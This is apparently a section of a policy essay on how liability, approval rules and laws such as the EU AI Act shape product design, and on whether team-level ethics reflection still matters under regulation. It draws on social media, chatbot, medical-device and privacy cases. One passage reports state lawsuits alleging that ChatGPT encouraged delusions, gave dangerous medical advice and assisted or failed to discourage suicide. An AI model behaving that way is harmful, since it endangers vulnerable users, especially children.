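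Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks companies are settling even cases they might win, because a jury could award a massive sum. Each settlement also leaves the two sides with less information about what the remaining cases are worth. A product team learns from a confidential settlement that the company paid, but not which feature a jury would have blamed.

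### Lawsuits over chatbots

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, but no court has yet decided their claims. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the complaints allege the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

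The private suits started earlier and have coincided with changes to the product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls, which it launched in September. Parents can set hours when their child cannot use ChatGPT, and may receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI might have been working on these controls already, so the timing is only suggestive evidence that the lawsuit prompted them.

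Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made a more expensive change. Families had sued it over suicides and other harm to teenagers, and regulators had begun asking questions. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which were the main use of its product. The company faced lawsuits, possible legislation and bad publicity at the same time, so nobody can say which was decisive.

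It may be easier to hold companies liable for chatbots than for video feeds. A stored conversation records exactly what the chatbot told the user, and because the company's own model generated those replies, the company has a weaker argument that it merely carried someone else's speech. It is still difficult to prove that a conversation caused a suicide.

### What approval has done for medicines and devices

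In most countries, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted trial evidence of its benefit and safety. No large country requires a chatbot to pass a similar test. Approval rules require the company to show that the drug is safe enough, whereas under liability an injured patient has to show that it was not.

The best-known success of approval rules is keeping thalidomide off the US market. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative, which was already on sale in Europe, because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. More than 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, but very few in the United States.

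Congress then required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the change cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and concluded that it had cost patients more than it saved them. Some of the fall probably had other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the decline was steeper in the United States.

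Medical devices allow a more direct comparison, because the EU has traditionally approved many of them on less clinical evidence than the United States requires. Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 309 heart, bone and nerve devices that had received European approval. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27% of those approved first in Europe and 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, they estimated that the rate was almost three times as high for those approved first in Europe. Companies chose where to seek approval first, and some may have taken their riskier products to Europe, but stricter testing probably still prevented some harm.

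It also made patients wait, including some who needed the devices. Grennan and Town (2020) weighed the two effects for coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. In their model, the American requirements came close to the best balance, while Europe would have gained from more testing before sale. This finding contradicts the idea that approval rules are always too strict, but it applies to one type of device.

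Delay also depends on how many reviewers a regulator can afford. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff and work to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of patients' lives. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, patients lost about 56,000 years of life to drugs that later proved unsafe. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, which suggests that hurried reviewers missed some of them.

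An AI regulator would have a harder job than a drug regulator. A medicine's chemical composition stays the same, and researchers can count deaths among patients with a particular disease, whereas a chatbot has countless uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. Product development would nearly stop if officials had to approve each of the thousands of A/B tests that a company like Netflix runs every year. Approval is more workable for a few large decisions, such as releasing a new frontier model or introducing endless play for children.

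### AI law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on the subject. Since February 2025 it has banned some practices, including AI that uses manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

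The EU has postponed the act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or marks students' exams, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready in time. Once the requirements apply, companies will have to manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and complete an assessment before sale. They will carry out most of these assessments themselves, so the system will have little in common with FDA approval.

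The United States has no comparable federal law. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which would probably matter less to a company that raises tens of billions of dollars than the embarrassment of being penalized.

Three major proposals were before members of Congress in early December 2026, and none of them was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would change a developer's decision:

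- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know that the government could block a model but have less guidance on what it must achieve.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

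The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the combination that works best in Shavell's model. Evaluators could see risks that the company had not disclosed, and liability would give the company a reason to deal with risks the evaluators missed. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, while leading companies release several models a year. All three proposals concern frontier AI, so the video company could probably keep its endless feed under any of them.

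### Which objections does the evidence support?

Critics are largely right that rules are slow. The states sued Meta in 2023 over harm that newspapers had reported in 2021, and a child who was 12 at the time of those reports was about 17 when Meta settled. The EU wrote deadlines into the AI Act and then postponed them. But rules can work faster. TikTok suspended its reward scheme within days, and YouTube changed its autoplay setting before the Children's Code was fully in force. Both companies had a clear duty to consider the risk beforehand, so officials did not have to wait years for proof of harm.

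Large companies influence the rules. In 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk, and the final act does not automatically classify them that way. Other companies and some governments wanted the same thing, so OpenAI's effect is uncertain. Meta's settlement is a clearer example, because Meta, the defendant, helped write conditions that put pressure on its two main competitors. Those conditions may still be good for teenagers.

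Rules can be hard on small companies, and the evidence for this is strong. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the EU's 2018 data protection law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the rate at which new ones arrived. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect, and that the market for these suppliers became 17% more concentrated, mostly to Google's benefit. Approval rules have a similar effect in medical devices. Stern (2017) found that the first company with a new kind of device waited 7.2 months longer for the FDA's decision than the next company did, and that firms short of money were less likely to go first.

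Liability can also reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo (2022) found a large drop in new implant designs after lawsuits over failed implants frightened American suppliers of the plastics used in them, even though other companies made the implants. A developer that supplies a model to thousands of small businesses might likewise withdraw it from risky fields such as medicine.

Legislators can reduce these costs by exempting small companies, as the strictest parts of the Digital Services Act and SB 53 do. This works well for social media, where only a platform with millions of users can harm millions of teenagers, but less well for AI, since a small company could release a dangerous model.

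The objection that fines are too small is partly right. Meta's settlement costs at most $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and its shares rose by about 1% on the day of the announcement. Florida refused to join and called the payments "peanuts". But in a separate New Mexico case, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

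A fine can be small relative to total revenue and still deter a harmful feature if it exceeds what the feature earns. In Meta's own test, visible likes were worth about 1% of advertising revenue, so an annual penalty of roughly that size could have made hiding them cheaper. But the penalty has to depend on what the company does next. Meta owes most of the settlement money regardless of how it designs its next feature, so the payments give its teams no reason to design that feature differently. The time limits do constrain those teams, because any increase in teenagers' viewing time now has to fit within two hours a day.

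## Is team-level reflection still needed where strong rules exist?

Suppose a law requires every short-video app to pause after an hour if the viewer is under 18. The engineers add the pause because the company's lawyers tell them to, and teenagers sleep more, even though nobody on the team thought about sleep. If rules can do this, ethics workshops may be unnecessary where the rules are good enough.

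A team that only follows rules isn't practising responsible innovation, because reflexivity is part of the definition, but meeting the definition doesn't in itself help users such as teenagers. It is more useful to ask whether, under the same rules, teams that reflect make better products than teams that don't.

### What a rule leaves to the team

In 2023, Lange and colleagues argued for workshops partly because technology changes faster than legislation. Engineers therefore often work on products that no law covers. Where a law does exist, legislators have usually written it broadly enough to fit products they could not foresee, so engineers have to work out what it means for theirs. For example, a duty to give teenagers "appropriate" protection does not specify how long the video team should make a pause or how easily a viewer may skip it.

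Team-level reflection can also happen early in a project, when the team can still choose between several designs. Its plans may go from vague to fixed within weeks or months. A reviewer who arrives later can reject the proposed design but will struggle to ask for one that the team never mentioned. For instance, a regulator who knew only of the endless and pausing feeds could not have required the third version in the earlier worked example.

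This argument is plausible, but Lange and colleagues present it as conceptual, not as evidence that workshops improve products. There are also clear examples of rules working without workshops. Nothing in the accounts of TikTok's withdrawn reward scheme or YouTube's change to autoplay suggests that an ethics workshop played a part. At Meta, staff research on like counts had led only to an optional setting before the states sued.

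Autoplay and reward points are easy to see from outside the company and to describe in a legal order. A rule about how strongly a recommendation algorithm should favour exciting videos at midnight is much harder to write. Regulators can set a general duty, but people inside the company decide what it means in practice.

### What privacy officers did with a vague law

The history of corporate privacy work in the United States shows how much the people who do it can matter. In a 1994 study of seven American companies, H. Jeff Smith found that executives seldom considered privacy when making important decisions. One middle manager said that he and his colleagues usually didn't know the right answer, so "we just try something". By 2012, although Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, many large companies had a chief privacy officer, and the profession's main association had more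 than 12,000 members.

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, the Berkeley scholars Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers said specific privacy statutes had a limited influence on their work. They paid more attention to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had begun to apply its general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices to personal data. The FTC's public workshops let campaigners challenge companies in front of reporters and officials. Most states also required companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their data, so failures became public.

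The FTC's standard was vague, which gave the officers influence. Executives could not look up what customers would consider unfair next year, so they relied on the officers to anticipate it. One officer recalled that the bosses wanted "a wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to define it.

*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) describes how such officers used this freedom. They trained employees inside product units to spot privacy problems while a design could still change. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more in business units who handled it as part of their jobs. Senior executives in those units were responsible for the results, and an officer who heard bad news could send in auditors. In effect, these companies combined team-level work with authority above the team.

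The same article compares the United States with Germany, France and Spain. Leading German companies had built privacy into product decisions much as American ones had. Spanish companies tended to leave it to a central legal staff, French companies were inconsistent, and both focused on detailed registration and reporting requirements. German officers were confident they complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said full compliance was impossible. A French officer with experience of all four countries suggested that the Germans thought of compliance as an ongoing programme, while the others focused on formalities.

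Bamberger and Mulligan conclude that broad duties can make companies develop their own expertise, while detailed rules encourage them to treat compliance as a checklist. But they doubt that companies will pursue aims that conflict with their profits unless campaigners are strong or a lawsuit is a real possibility. In Germany, some of the pressure on companies came from works councils, which represent employees, and from data protection officers, whom the law requires larger companies to appoint.

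Bamberger and Mulligan chose respected officers at mostly large companies to learn about best practice, so their findings do not describe the average company. They also studied how companies organised privacy work, not whether those companies collected less data or used it more fairly.

### Did the policies reach the engineers?

Even an excellent policy from a privacy officer may have no effect on an app if its designers never hear about it. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) looked for the effects of such policies among designers. He interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and other technologists, and based the article on those with experience of high-technology companies. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms.

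The privacy officers had talked about trust and customers' expectations, but many of the technologists thought that privacy meant telling users what would happen to their data, or encrypting it. Several remembered hearing about privacy only in their first days at the company, in one case from a five-minute video. Checklists for privacy in design either did not exist or went unused. When a privacy problem came up at one company, it was added to the engineers' queue of tasks, behind speed and functionality. Engineers with no training in privacy then made the decisions as they went along.

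Waldman's findings are some of the best evidence that team-level work is needed. A rule or policy that depends on judgement does little if the people applying it have a much narrower idea of its purpose. But Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other people's contacts, and he does not claim that they represent all designers. He also did not compare officers and engineers at the same companies, so he cannot say that any particular officer's programme had failed.

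Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at getting their designers to consider privacy. So regulation may make team-level work more effective rather than replace it. Other research also suggests this. Ahlawat and colleagues found that a legal requirement was the strongest argument ethics staff had, and Deng and colleagues' review found that regulation helped such staff win resources. In Short and Toffel's study, companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were monitoring them.

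### When compliance replaces the aim

The vague laws that gave privacy officers influence can also let companies decide what the law requires of them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened with American laws against discrimination at work. Waldman (2020) summarises Edelman's theory and applies it to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise*.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers but does not define it. Companies therefore asked their lawyers and personnel staff what to do, who tended to treat the problem as one of avoiding lawsuits. They wrote policies, ran training courses, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures. Some of this helped, but a company could give its diversity officer no power, or run a complaints panel that rejected every complaint.

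As such measures spread, judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer was obeying the law. In 1986 the Supreme Court suggested that a good complaints procedure might protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, though merely having one would not. In 1998 the court made this a formal defence for employers who could show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. By then companies had helped to shape the standard by which courts judged them. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

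Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance software, and watched demonstrations of the software. Terms such as "privacy by design" are so unclear that staff can interpret them as a way to reduce the company's legal risk. Clear rules often require a procedure, and software can produce records showing that the company followed it. He accepts that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, and he thinks the process is incomplete and reversible.

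Waldman and the two Berkeley scholars describe the same kind of law but reach nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they talked to different people. An officer at a leading company may well have more power, and a rosier view of the company's programme, than an engineer who has never used the programme. The accounts are also compatible, because a vague law gives discretion to a company's own experts, who may use it to protect the public or the company, depending on who can punish them for getting it wrong.

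If a court or regulator began to accept an ethics workshop as proof that a company had taken reasonable care, the video company would have a reason to send every team to one, keep the attendance list, and launch the endless feed with a better legal defence. Google's workshops are voluntary and have no such legal standing, which protects them from this use. A regulator who wants teams to reflect would do better to ask what they changed as a result of the workshop.

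### Where profit matters less

Commercial pressure does not seem to be the only thing that keeps good principles out of products. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with people from law enforcement, research, civil society and business who design and govern AI systems against human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, but Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that ethical concerns still got lost at four points.

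Sometimes people didn't recognise the concern. One interviewee searched visa records, travel histories and financial data for signs of trafficking. When the researchers asked whether such indicators could lead to racial profiling, the interviewee had nothing to add. In other cases people recognised a concern but gave something else more weight. An investigator using data from the dark web thought that strict protection of personal data hindered the fight against exploitation, whereas an interviewee who worked with police accepted less effective investigations to avoid identifying individuals.

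Others knew what they wanted to do but lacked the means. A researcher building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with the people it would affect, but the fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the authority to do so. The prototype remained unfinished. Finally, even when a concern influenced a tool's design, the tool might go unused or unmaintained. Some tools ended when the staff who ran them left.

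Some teams did act on their concerns. The developers of a screening tool for workers considered storing photographs, which front-line staff wanted for telling apart people with similar names, but left them out after deciding that the photographs could endanger workers. A team member credited the project's careful fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that acting on a concern depended at least on time and money, contact with people who saw the problem differently, and a recognised mandate. One researcher could refuse to share victims' data with the police because protecting victims was the unit's official task.

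So commercial incentives are only part of the explanation. The missed risk of profiling fits Gogoll's account, in which people fail to see the ethical side of what they know. In the dispute over personal data, however, both interviewees had thought about the issue and still disagreed. More reflection might not lead them to agree, and neither was necessarily protecting anyone's profits.

The study is only a partial test, however. Some participants worked in business, and one of them said that revenue had to come first. Charities need money too, and an adviser to non-profit groups remarked that a project's customer is its donor, not the people it is meant to help. A donor who bases funding on the number of victims identified could distort a project much as a target for viewing time distorts a video feed. The researchers also relied on what people told them, without watching them work, and interviewed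 no survivors of trafficking.

Given this study and the privacy research, the strict claim that team-level work is always necessary looks wrong, but the milder claim looks reasonable. A precise, enforced rule can remove a known harm whatever the engineers think. Somebody close to the design has to notice the problem when nobody has yet named the harm, or when a duty leaves room for judgement. That person need not have attended a workshop, and a workshop may not help if everyone there has the same blind spot. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want permanent arrangements that let affected people influence technical decisions, because a single consultation can easily be for show.

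### Passing a conflict upwards

A team that has noticed a value conflict still needs a way to escalate it. The team could record each conflict it cannot settle in a workshop, and the company could require a named executive to respond in writing before launch. If the team and the executive still disagreed, the record would go to a person or committee with the power to stop the product.

The video team might record that endless play reduces teenagers' sleep, that a pause after an hour would cost the company $3.2 million a year, and that the team recommends the pause. The head of product could accept the recommendation, or reject it and explain why. A rejection would go to the board's safety committee automatically, so no engineer would have to decide whether to bypass their boss. Under this process, when Meta's researchers ended up defending the refusal of private accounts, a dated record of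 their original advice would at least have survived alongside their note.

Google's facilitators already document the conflicts between values that arise in workshops, but the method Lange and colleagues described in 2023 has no step for referring unresolved conflicts to an executive. Do-Ngoc and Carmel propose a fuller record, which they have not tested. It would state what concerns people raised, whose interests came first, who decided and on what grounds. It would also list rejected alternatives and data the team chose not to collect, since an inspector cannot find these by examining the finished product.

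The companies Bamberger and Mulligan studied commonly named a responsible executive. Heads of business units answered for privacy, and specially trained staff referred difficult questions to experts. The duty to reply in writing to a team's ethical objection is still a proposal. Its nearest legal equivalent is the monthly update that California's SB 53 guarantees to employees who report certain serious dangers.

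Some companies also already have a way to take concerns to senior leadership. German law protects the data protection officer's job, independence and direct access to the company's leadership, but the officer has no veto and may still be overruled. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt the release of a model. A further step would be to give product teams the right to bring disputes to such a committee. None of these studies describes a company that has combined all the parts.

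The written record could be the hardest part to introduce. Meta's internal documents became evidence against it in court, and a cautious lawyer might advise any company not to write down that its engineers preferred a safer product. Regulators could make the record compulsory, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that funders could require something similar of the projects they pay for. But executives might then answer every objection with the same approved paragraph. A company could test the new procedure by giving it to half of its teams, chosen at random, letting the rest hold ordinary workshops, and comparing what the two groups launch.
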